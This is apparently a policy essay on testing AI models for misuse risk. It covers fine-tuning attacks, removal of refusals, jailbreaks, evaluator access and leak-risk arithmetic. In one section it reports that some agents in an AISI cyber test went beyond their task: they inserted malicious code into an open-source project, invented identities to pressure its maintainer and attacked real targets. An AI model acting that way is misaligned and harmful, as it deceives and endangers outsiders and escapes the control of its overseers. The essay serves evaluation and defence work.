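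Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and should specify technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This criticism applies to OpenAI, which specified skill and money but gave no deadline. Its attacker is also a skilled machine-learning team, while its threshold for High in biology concerns help to novices. The two fit together only if the team passes the retrained model on to a novice, and OpenAI should have stated this in its report.

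### What a small budget can add

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found a large improvement in hacking with an assumed budget of less than $36, whereas OpenAI assumed at least a million dollars and found little improvement. The attacker in the 2025 paper had eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and no outside help. The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight coding model, and the test was 36 puzzles from a high-school hacking competition.

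They tried five ways of improving the model's results:

- letting it make more attempts
- letting it work longer on each attempt
- having it revise its own instructions after a failure
- fine-tuning it on its own successful solutions
- having it redesign its own sequence of steps

The model solved 58% of the puzzles on average with a single attempt. The best method raised this to at least 81%. Some of the gain comes from counting a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, but an attacker can often make several attempts too.

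Revising the instructions worked best, and that needs only the ability to send prompts. Fine-tuning on 33 successful solutions improved results on new puzzles, but longer training made the model's attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that someone who holds the weights gains ability from retraining. Customers could also revise the instructions, so a test of the service that skipped this step would underestimate what they can do. The holder's advantage is that no company is watching the failed attempts and closing the account.

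Where the attack takes place also matters. Someone studying a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, while a live website may lock them out after a few failures. Wallace and colleagues made a similar point when they estimated that their fine-tuned model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of professional puzzles. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay hidden.

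The results from OpenAI and Wei's team probably differ more because of the models than the budgets. OpenAI's model had already been through extensive training for long tasks, so it had less room to improve. An evaluator can't know in advance how much room a model has. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until scores stop rising, and showing that plateau in the report.

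### Testing before and after an open release

A developer can correct a mistake in a model that it hosts. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month and OpenAI could not have recalled. A stolen model is just as hard to recall, although fewer people may have it.

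The weights should therefore be tested before release, and one case from 2026 shows how hard this is to do well. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. By the company's figures, the model completed 105 tasks on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 29 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

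According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, GLM-5.3's cybersecurity gains came from training the same base model further. This is better evidence than Wei's experiment that more training can add much ability. An evaluator who had tested GLM-5.2 with a few hours of fine-tuning would have badly underestimated what someone with a developer's resources could turn it into. Few attackers have those resources, but states might.

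Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tested it with Chinese security teams, who it says found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, describe a staged release in which selected security partners evaluated the model under controlled conditions before wider access. They say developers should treat worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before publishing weights, but in describing GLM-5.3's release they don't say whether anyone ran such tests on it.

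The main outside assessments appeared after the release. On 17 September, 20 days after Z.ai released the weights, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment rating GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic also made a version of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals that could still do most of its normal tasks.

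Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has reasons to stress the dangers of open ones. But the weights are public, so anyone with the equipment can repeat its tests. Timing is a more serious problem, because by September a bad result could warn people but couldn't undo the release. If Z.ai had given CAISI and others the weights in early August, with permission to retrain the model, the results could have affected its decision about the release.

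### Whether training revealed the ability or taught it

Testing with the weights can also overstate the danger. Suppose a team of virologists writes a thousand expert answers and fine-tunes a model on them. If the model then answers similar questions well, the fine-tuning may have drawn out knowledge the model already had, or it may have added the team's own. A thief without virologists could benefit only from what the model already knew.

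The evaluator can compare several results to judge which happened.

| Check | Suggests that training revealed the ability | Suggests that training taught it |
|---|---|---|
| Train on harmless text only | Dangerous ability rises anyway | Little changes |
| Train on some dangerous topics, test on others | Scores rise on topics that were not in the training data | Scores rise only on the topics in the data |
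| Count the examples needed | A large jump after very few | A slow rise that depends on how much dangerous data the team adds |
| Give the same training to a similar model that never had the knowledge | That model gains much less | That model gains about as much |

None of these checks is conclusive alone, so the evaluator should use more than one. For example, a model may improve on new topics because training taught it a general skill, such as checking its work. Che and colleagues' results are fairly clear because a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Sixty-four examples could hardly have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have been there already.

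Wei and colleagues trained the model only on solutions it had found itself, partly because outside expertise would have made it unclear whether the model or the outside source had created the risk. But real attackers do use outside knowledge, so a test like this may underestimate the danger.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in their biology results to removing refusals, which reveals what the model knows, and to the browsing tool, which brings in information from the web. A novice can search the web without a model, so some of the gain from browsing doesn't come from the model. The researchers also acknowledge that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have. Their result is therefore an upper estimate for a novice working alone.

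How much an attacker could teach a model depends on their resources. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might hold the weights into four groups. Ordinary users run the model with ready-made tools. Skilled developers can retrain it on one machine using public software. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build systems around it, and well-resourced actors have money and data on the scale of a model developer. An evaluator can test in corresponding stages, starting with the model and any modified versions already on the internet, then retraining with a small fixed budget and public data, then retraining fully, and finally retraining with private data and expert help. If the model becomes dangerous only at the last stage, the report should say so.

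### Models that never saw the dangerous data

Some developers remove dangerous text from the training data so that an attacker has less to reveal. The evidence for this is better than the evidence for unlearning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous biological abilities through fine-tuning as methods applied after training did.

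OpenAI's result was less encouraging. It roughly halved several kinds of biology text in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Halving the text is much milder than removing it, which may explain the weaker result. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't publish how much they filtered, which makes such comparisons difficult.

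If a model's training data was filtered well, fine-tuning it on dangerous material mostly teaches it new knowledge. How much danger the result shows therefore depends on whether an attacker could get that material. The evaluator should record how much data the team used and where it came from. A team that needed unpublished laboratory notes has shown much less danger than one that used public papers.

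Evaluators should also test the model with relevant documents in its prompt, because filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. Casper and colleagues describe a filtered model that could still answer questions on biological threats when researchers supplied a textbook or paper containing the answers. An attacker who can find such a document may not need to retrain the model.

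### Marginal risk and the existing open models

Developers who publish weights often argue that the marginal risk is small, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what already available tools and models allow. If an attacker can download an equally capable model today, publishing another adds little. This argument is sound in principle, and it was a large part of OpenAI's case for gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's model card, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most of the card's biology tests.

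An evaluator comparing a new model with older ones has to treat them all the same way. Retraining only the new model makes it look too dangerous, while retraining only the older ones makes it look too safe. Equal treatment takes a lot of resources, and Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity for it. They also mention that two models with equal scores could differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or how often they hallucinate.

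The baseline also has to be something the attacker can use. A closed model counts only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards, so o3 without refusals is not a fair baseline for the public, who never had that version. Zhang notes that marginal-risk results are hard to interpret without shared baselines, and that these are hard to establish.

The marginal risk of releasing or losing a model's weights depends heavily on the date and on which models it is compared with, as GLM-5.3 shows. When Z.ai released it, the best open baseline was weaker. On one of Anthropic's own hacking benchmarks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, according to Kumari. The marginal risk of the release was therefore probably considerable, and it would have been a poor defence to say that others already offered the same capability.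 A month later, that defence would have been better for other releases, because GLM-5.3 was already available. On a different test, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, so for this kind of work a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would have added less in October than in July.

A further weakness of the reply, which Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both recognise, is that small increases add up. If the best open model scores 40% on a test of dangerous biology and each new release scores 3 points higher than the last, ten developers could each report, correctly, that their model adds very little, and the best open model would then score 70%. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is regardless of what else exists. A developer could set a fixed score above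 which it will not publish weights, whatever its competitors have done. Competitors might still publish, but the limit would not rise with every release.

### Whether a thief needs the model

Another reply is that stealing the weights of a leading model takes a very capable organisation, which probably has its own experts and so needs the model least. Barnett and Thiergart made a similar argument about states in 2024. The argument is somewhat persuasive in biology, where a government with a weapons programme may learn little from a chatbot that advises at the level of a good graduate student.

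Hackers who can steal a model may still be beginners in biology, and could gain as much from it as any other novice. They may also sell the weights, publish them or leak them through carelessness, and then the people who obtain them matter more than the thieves.

Even a thief who already has experts can gain from a model that lets them do more. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced groups that use AI to remove bottlenecks and expand their operations. Kumari reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working exploit for the Chrome browser from public information about two known flaws. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40. An intelligence agency could have built the exploit without the model, but it would have needed someone able to write it, and such people are scarce.

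To test the reply that a thief "could have done it anyway," the evaluator should use testers as skilled as the thief and measure how much faster or cheaper they work with the model and whether they can do anything new. If experts do the same job in a tenth of the time, the reply is true but leaves out most of the danger. If they work no faster, the reply is probably right for that kind of attacker.

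### What changes for an insider

An employee with access to the weights doesn't have to steal them, or to remove the safeguards if the company already has a helpful-only version. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning study represents a senior insider's access better than a thief's, because it used the company's own training system and some of its private data.

An insider, however, works where the company can watch. A training run that costs a million dollars would be hard to hide, but one that costs less than $36, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment, may look like ordinary work. An evaluator should therefore test an insider with a small budget as well as a large one. For example, the company could give a researcher an ordinary staff account, pair them with an outside expert in the harmful subject, and ask them to get as much dangerous help as possible without telling the security team. The report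 should state what they obtained and how long it took anyone to notice.

Testing also creates retrained models that an insider could steal. OpenAI had to make maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss to run its study, though it did not release them. Anyone who copied one would have got the results of expensive retraining without needing the money, data or skill to do it. Companies that run these tests should guard the retrained copies at least as carefully as the original weights, limit who can run them, and delete them when the evaluation is finished.

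## What to do when the evaluator has less access or skill than the attacker

To test what a thief could do with a stolen model, evaluators need things that only the developer can supply, such as a helpful-only version, permission to retrain it and enough time. Outside evaluators often get much less. If they fail to get dangerous help from the model, the result may show only that a few people with a restricted account and a few days couldn't do it.

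### What outside evaluators get

In 2025 Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators could often send the model questions, and sometimes read its written reasoning, but could not examine its internals. Companies also gave them limited technical information, much of which they could not check.

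In 2026, SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers. Both teams still had only black-box access, but filters no longer kept them from testing the models' abilities.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, or 16 working days. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They were reviewing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, so the pilot is good evidence that a company can host outsiders for weeks, but weak evidence that evaluators get this much access when testing for dangerous capabilities.

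### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between what evaluators may do to the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. A team can have good access in one respect and poor access in another. For example, permission to retrain a model is of little use to a team that has four days to choose the data, run the training and test the result.

Information about a model helps evaluators interpret its behavior. A model may fail to answer because it lacks the knowledge, or because its system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) forbids the subject. An evaluator who has read the system prompt is more likely to know which. Charnock and colleagues also want companies to share information about training data, safeguards and their own test results. For test results, this could range from a yes-or-no assurance to full reports and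 transcripts.

Evaluators with one to three weeks may often find only the obvious problems, because they have to rely on existing tests and tools. Designing new tests, building scaffolding and repeating failed runs all take longer. But if the company keeps changing the model during a long evaluation, the results may apply to a version that is never released.

Charnock and colleagues combine these ideas into three access levels, AL1 to AL3:

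| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Matching phrase in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

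The Code asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. The last column is therefore Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, which they expect to change.

Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. Their argument about missed dangers is stronger. Che and colleagues, for example, used fine-tuning to recover biology knowledge that every text attack had missed. The argument about false alarms depends mostly on evaluators having more time and context. They can then repeat a surprising result to see whether it was luck, and find out whether the danger would arise in the real product.

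Deeper access to the model probably reduces false alarms only when evaluators also get more information and time. More power over the model can even increase false alarms, for instance if fine-tuning teaches the model a skill that the evaluators then report as one it already had.

### Capability jumps or attackers

Charnock and colleagues scale access mainly to how much more capable a model is than earlier ones. The alternative is to scale it to what the likely attackers could do to the model. The two rules can lead to very different levels of access for the same model.

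A company that scales evaluation to the size of the capability jump doesn't need a complete list of attackers, which it probably doesn't have. This approach also directs scarce evaluators to the models that people understand least, and it avoids a month of white-box testing for a small update.

But nobody knows how big the jump is until someone has tested the model. GLM-5.3 made large gains in hacking over GLM-5.2, but a company might have called it a minor update because the two shared a base model. If the company's own quick test misses such a jump, outside evaluators get too little access under the rule to find it.

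The rule also doesn't account for changes in who can reach the model. Suppose a company that sells a model through a chat service now plans to publish the weights. The capability jump is zero, so the rule suggests AL1, even though attackers will soon be able to retrain the model freely. Small jumps can also add up, as they do with marginal risk, until the model is far more dangerous than the last one that was thoroughly tested.

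I think evaluators should have at least the access an attacker would have, and the time and new work they put in should depend on how much the model has improved since the last evaluation. An evaluator who wants to know what someone could do with a stolen model needs permission to retrain it, even if the update is small. For a small update, they can repeat the previous training and tests in a few days. After a large one, they should expect the old tests to be too easy and allow time to write harder ones.

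### The gap in skill and effort

An evaluator can have the same access as an attacker and still get much less out of the model. In Project Naptime, Google researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a set of software flaws from 5% to 71% by giving it tools that a human specialist would use, such as a debugger. They did not need the weights, and any skilled customer could have done the same.

More recent results are similar. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises AISI's December 2025 finding that better scaffolding consistently improved models' results on its cyber tests. Evaluators also usually cap how much computing an agent may use on a task. In 2026 AISI reported that when it raised this cap, models solved harder tasks, and its estimate of how quickly the best models were improving also changed.

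A time limit on test runs can hide what a model is able to do. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra's median time to break in was 42.6 hours and the median cost was $429, according to Help Net Security. An evaluator who stopped every run after a day would have recorded mostly failures and might have reported that the model could not break into the network. AISI thinks that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results further.

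Outside evaluators also have few people for the work. AISI, one of the largest government groups of its kind, has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of public money, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. It has to divide those employees among many models and several kinds of harm. RAND describes a single OC4 operation, the kind many foreign intelligence agencies can mount, as having 100 people for a year and a budget of $10 million. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, will receive about $10 million for all its work this year.

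Barnett and Thiergart's condition for misuse tests is that evaluators be better than the attackers. An outside team with resources like these should not claim to meet it when the attacker is a state.

### Making up for the shortfall

**Evaluators can ask for a helpful-only version of the model.** This remedy takes the least effort, because evaluators no longer spend their limited time getting past refusals. It closes the gap with an attacker who has a good jailbreak, and part of the gap with an attacker who has stolen the model. It doesn't help evaluators who lack the tools or subject knowledge to use the model well. Evaluators also depend on the company to supply a version that matches the released model in everything except its refusals. They can check this roughly by giving both versions the same harmless tasks. A large difference in scores would mean that the helpful-only results are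 weak evidence about the released model.

**The developer can run the deep test and an outsider can check it.** The developer already has the weights, the training system and staff who know the model, so nothing sensitive has to move. These checks vary widely in quality. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is better than nothing, but a company could truthfully say the same after running very few internal tests.

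An outside evaluator learns more by controlling part of the test. They could write the tasks and keep them secret until the developer has finished training the model, then choose at random which transcripts to read. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, when SecureBio ran some of the tests on the company's fine-tuned model. Even then, an outsider can check the developer's work but may never find out about methods the developer didn't try. The developer also has a commercial interest in a low score, so the outsider should ask for the number of training runs and the hours spent, as well as the best result.

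**Add a safety margin.** If the evaluators are weaker than the attacker, the company can act at a lower score than it otherwise would. Choosing the size of the margin is the hard part. One rough method is to record how the score rises as the evaluators put in more work, and to extend the trend to the attacker's level of effort:

estimated score = measured score + gain per doubling of effort × log₂(attacker's effort ÷ evaluators' effort)

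Suppose two evaluators spend five days each, or 10 days of work in total, and the model solves 20% of the tasks. Each time they doubled their effort, the score rose by 5 points. A criminal group at RAND's OC3 has about 900 days of work, which is 90 times as much, or about 6.5 doublings. The estimate for the group is 20 + 5 × 6.5, or about 52%. If the company had decided to add safeguards at 60%, it should add them for this model once the evaluators' own score reaches about 28%.

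The calculation makes the evaluators' assumptions clear, but its answer is unreliable. They might observe three doublings at most in 10 days, and the estimate extends the trend by more than six. Scores can level off, or jump when someone finds a better method. More hours with the original tools would probably not have taken GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 71%. A margin large enough to cover such a jump would mark almost every model as dangerous, and the company would start ignoring it.

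A margin also needs an expiry date. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) treats new agent frameworks and elicitation methods that appear after a release as a reason to test again. Retesting lets evaluators replace part of the margin with a measurement.

Whatever else they do, evaluators should claim only what their access supports, which takes no extra resources. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, argues more generally that evaluators should state the assumptions behind a result and defend them. A team with a week and a helpful-only model might write, "Two people could not get the model to complete the task in five days. We did not retrain it, and we do not know what a larger team would achieve."

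Honest wording doesn't help the company decide whether to release the model, and a careful statement of what the evaluators don't know may be all the evidence it has. The company may also quote the result and leave out the test conditions. Evaluators and the company should agree before the test that the company will publish both.

### When a realistic test can harm people

An evaluator who tries to match a capable attacker will want to give the model what the attacker has, including internet access. AISI did so in a July 2026 exercise with seven models, and some of the agents attacked real people.

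The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so these rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere.

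In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. The agent also sent people files that it intended them or their AI coding tools to run. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were careful.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system, and stopped the runs within about an hour. Nobody had been watching the evaluation itself as it ran. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that detection after the fact "will not be enough". Simon Willison (2026), a software developer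 who writes about AI, was surprised that the agents had run with unrestricted network access.

AISI gives several causes. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough. Nobody told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task, but some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

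Access to the open internet also distorted the measurement. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. Those later runs were not independent, so counting each success separately would have overstated how often a fresh agent succeeds.

Evaluators who intend to keep the internet off can have the same problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found the three break-ins already described, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). Its instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but the contractor's test environment was misconfigured. One model recognised that its targets were real and carried on, a second convinced itself they were simulated, and the newest stopped on its own. OpenAI disclosed a similar breakout at the same contractor. Written instructions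 are therefore a poor substitute for blocking the connection. In AISI's later simulation, telling Astra what was out of scope reduced its attacks on outsiders but did not end them.

### What AISI changed, and what it costs in realism

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations while they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Internet access used to be the default in this kind of test, but evaluators now have to justify it each time. AISI also promised extra checks that the agents can solve each task by the intended route.

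The Australian government published similar advice in November. *Securing AI testing environments* covers tests in which evaluators have reduced or switched off a model's safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, short-lived passwords and keys, and a rehearsed emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

These controls make the test less like a real attack, because a real attacker can look up anything, download any tool and contact anyone. AISI says it aims to preserve realism while constraining the agents. It can restore much of what the agents lose by putting common tools on the test network or allowing connections to a short list of sites. But the evaluators then have to guess which tools the model would use, and they may miss one that a capable model would have used.

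Testing a model without internet access sometimes makes no difference to the conclusion. The two Astra models broke into Zero Energy without it, so AISI can say that they have at least that much ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the same network are harder to interpret, because it might have succeeded with a search engine. An evaluator who reports such a failure should list the lack of internet access as a possible reason.

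Some attacks depend on deceiving people outside the network, and evaluators cannot ethically test those on strangers. They can use paid volunteers or simulate the outside world instead. Simulation is safer, but the model may recognise it. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation during AISI's tests. Even a real test machine contains clues. In April 2026 AISI ran an AI agent in a closed environment on its research platform, and despite some countermeasures the agent worked out which organisation was running it and identified one of the operators.

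It makes sense to start with the internet off and add access only if the model fails and the missing access could plausibly be why. The evaluator can then open one connection at a time while someone who can stop the run watches. This is slower than AISI's original method, which is another reason evaluators need more than a week.

### The security objection to deep access

Companies have a reasonable objection to giving outsiders more access, because what helps an evaluator would also help a thief or a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can see the probability a model gives each possible next word may be able to work out details of its architecture. They add that evaluators who study a model's filters learn the filters' weaknesses, and that people who work for several AI companies in turn may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. CNA reports that companies fear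 embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

The objection is strongest against giving evaluators a copy of the weights, because their own security may fail, and much weaker against access that keeps the weights on the company's servers. The company can let evaluators retrain a model or inspect its internal activity through an interface, with expiring accounts and logs of everything they do. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where two parties can work without seeing each other's secrets, may help later, but they are currently cumbersome and require every party to be online at the same time.

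OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood shows what a company may ask for in return for access. The evaluators had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could redact. In some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could independently disclose what a company had redacted, but not in this one. The device restrictions protect secrets with little effect on the result, but the publication restrictions do more harm because outsiders can't tell whether the company removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

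Deep access also takes up the company's time, since its staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single liaison and standard terms, so that the two sides don't spend a short evaluation negotiating. I find the case for supervised access convincing overall. If a company refuses even that but relies on an outside test to reassure the public, it should expect people to discount the result.

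### The dispute over AISI's access

An outside evaluator can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing. By September it had no access to Mythos 5.1. In a letter published that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had that model.

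On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites *Politico* reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told *Politico* that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier. Neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared.

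In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement did not name all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident about the immediate future, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so it has clearly had access to at least one newer OpenAI model. It is less clear whether Anthropic has given it Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

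AISI's access comes from voluntary agreements, which a company or its government can suspend without warning. If that happens, AISI can still buy an ordinary account for any publicly sold model and test the service as a customer would. It cannot buy a helpful-only version, and Mythos 5.1 is not sold to the public. A foreign intelligence service that steals the weights doesn't need anyone's permission, so the British evaluators could end up knowing less about a model than the attackers they are trying to protect the country from.

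American testing could make up for some of this if the results reached AISI, but a second team often finds what the first one missed. Evaluators who expect to lose access can write their tasks in advance and arrange for a partner abroad to run them. If neither is possible, they should say publicly which models they could not test, so that nobody mistakes a lack of findings for a good result.

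## Combine the results into an estimate of risk and report them

The tests described so far give a company several success rates for one model, depending on what the attacker can do to it. Each rate describes a situation that may never come about. A retrained copy of the weights could be very dangerous and still do no harm this year, because nobody has stolen it. To estimate the risk, the company has to weight each result by how many people will attempt the harm and how likely they are to get that kind of access:

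expected extra successes = Σ over actors [ attempts × Σ over types of access ( chance of that access × uplift with that access ) ]

The sign Σ means "add these up". Uplift here is an actor's success rate with the model minus their success rate without it. For each kind of actor, the chances must add up to 100%, including the chance that the actor doesn't use the model, in which case the uplift is zero. A novice and an intelligence agency that both have the model's weights need separate entries, because the same access helps them by different amounts.

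### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that one kind of attacker makes 20 serious attempts a year at some harmful task.

| What the attackers use | Success rate | Successes a year | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| The guarded service | 8% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| The model with its safeguards off | 40% | 8 | 7 |
| Fine-tuned weights | 55% | 11 | 10 |

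If every attacker has only the guarded service, the model adds 0.6 successes a year. Now suppose there is a probability p that the weights leak on 1 January and every attacker gets a copy. The expected number of extra successes is then

0.6 × (1 − p) + 10 × p = 0.6 + 9.4p

With a 5% chance of a leak, the total is 1.07. At about 6.4%, the total is 1.2, and the possible leak adds as much risk as a year of selling the guarded service.

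That calculation assumes that every attacker can run and retrain a very large model. If only half of them can, the others stay with the guarded service, and a leak produces 5.3 extra successes instead of 10. The total becomes 0.6 + 4.7p, which is double the guarded figure when the chance of a leak is about 13%. An evaluator who has tested the weights with both a small and a large budget can estimate what share of attackers belongs in each group.

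The row with the safeguards off matters when someone publishes a jailbreak. If it works for every attacker and the company takes 34 days to block it, those 34 days add about as many successes as a whole year with the safeguards on. This assumes that attackers spread their attempts evenly and start using the jailbreak immediately, so it probably overstates the effect of a short gap.

A leak also lasts longer than a jailbreak. If the chance of a leak is 5% each year, there is about a 14% chance that the weights have leaked before the third year's attempts begin, including any leak in that year. The expected number of extra successes in the third year is 1.9, even though the model and the service have not changed.

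The company can use the same arithmetic to decide what to protect. If the chance of a leak is 10%, halving it prevents about 0.47 successes a year, while halving the uplift from the guarded service prevents about 0.27. If the chance of a leak is 5%, halving the uplift with better filters prevents slightly more successes than halving the chance of a leak. A company that had tested only the service couldn't make this comparison, because it would have no figure for the weights.

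An expected value can mislead readers, though. In the example, the total of 1.07 is an average of two different possible years, one with 0.6 extra successes and one with 10. A government planning for emergencies needs both figures and the chance of each.

### Which inputs are least certain

Nobody outside the attackers' own circles knows how many serious attempts to expect, because attempts at catastrophic harm are rare and the people who make them try to keep them secret. But this number cancels out of some decisions. With 200 attempts instead of 20, every entry in the last column of the table becomes ten times as large, but the total still doubles when the probability of a leak reaches 6.4%. The number of attempts matters a great deal to whether the company should release the model, and much less to whether it should spend its next million dollars on filters or security.

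The cancellation fails if the model attracts new attackers. Suppose the guarded service encourages ten more people to try, so there are 30 attempts a year with an 8% success rate instead of 20 with a 5% success rate. The service then adds 1.4 successes a year, more than twice the original estimate. Tests with recruited participants cannot measure this effect, because the organisers decide how many people make the attempt.

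The chance of a leak is almost as hard to estimate, since companies publish little about their defences and victims rarely disclose thefts by states. In the example, raising it from 2% to 20% increases the total from 0.79 to 2.48. An evaluator should show the result across such a range and say who supplied the range, because an estimate of 1% might come from the company's security team, which is responsible for preventing the leak.

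Small uplifts are also difficult to measure. An experiment needs more than 1,000 people in each group to distinguish a success rate of 8% from one of 5% by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm), but only about 20 to distinguish 40% from 5%. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was therefore far too small to rule out an uplift of three points. A company will usually have a fairly good estimate of what the model can do without safeguards but a poor estimate of the small amount of help that gets through them, even though most of its customers use the service with safeguards.

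All of these rates come from test tasks, which are easier to repeat and mark than real attacks. Someone has to judge how much of the measured uplift would remain in a real attack, where the attacker may face bad luck, missing materials and the police. CSIS recommends recording which human interventions and physical constraints remain after the model has helped, which lets readers check that judgement. For example, if the test ended with a written laboratory protocol, the attacker would still have to do the laboratory work.

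The formula also counts every successful attack equally. A model that lets one group attack 50 hospitals at once may not raise the group's success rate. CSIS wants evaluators to measure changes in speed, scale, reliability, concealment and the expertise required, and to ask whether the same ability helps defenders. Evaluators can include scale by running the calculation separately for small and large attacks. If the model helps defenders, the success rate falls in every row, including the one without the model, but evaluators rarely have a measurement of this effect.

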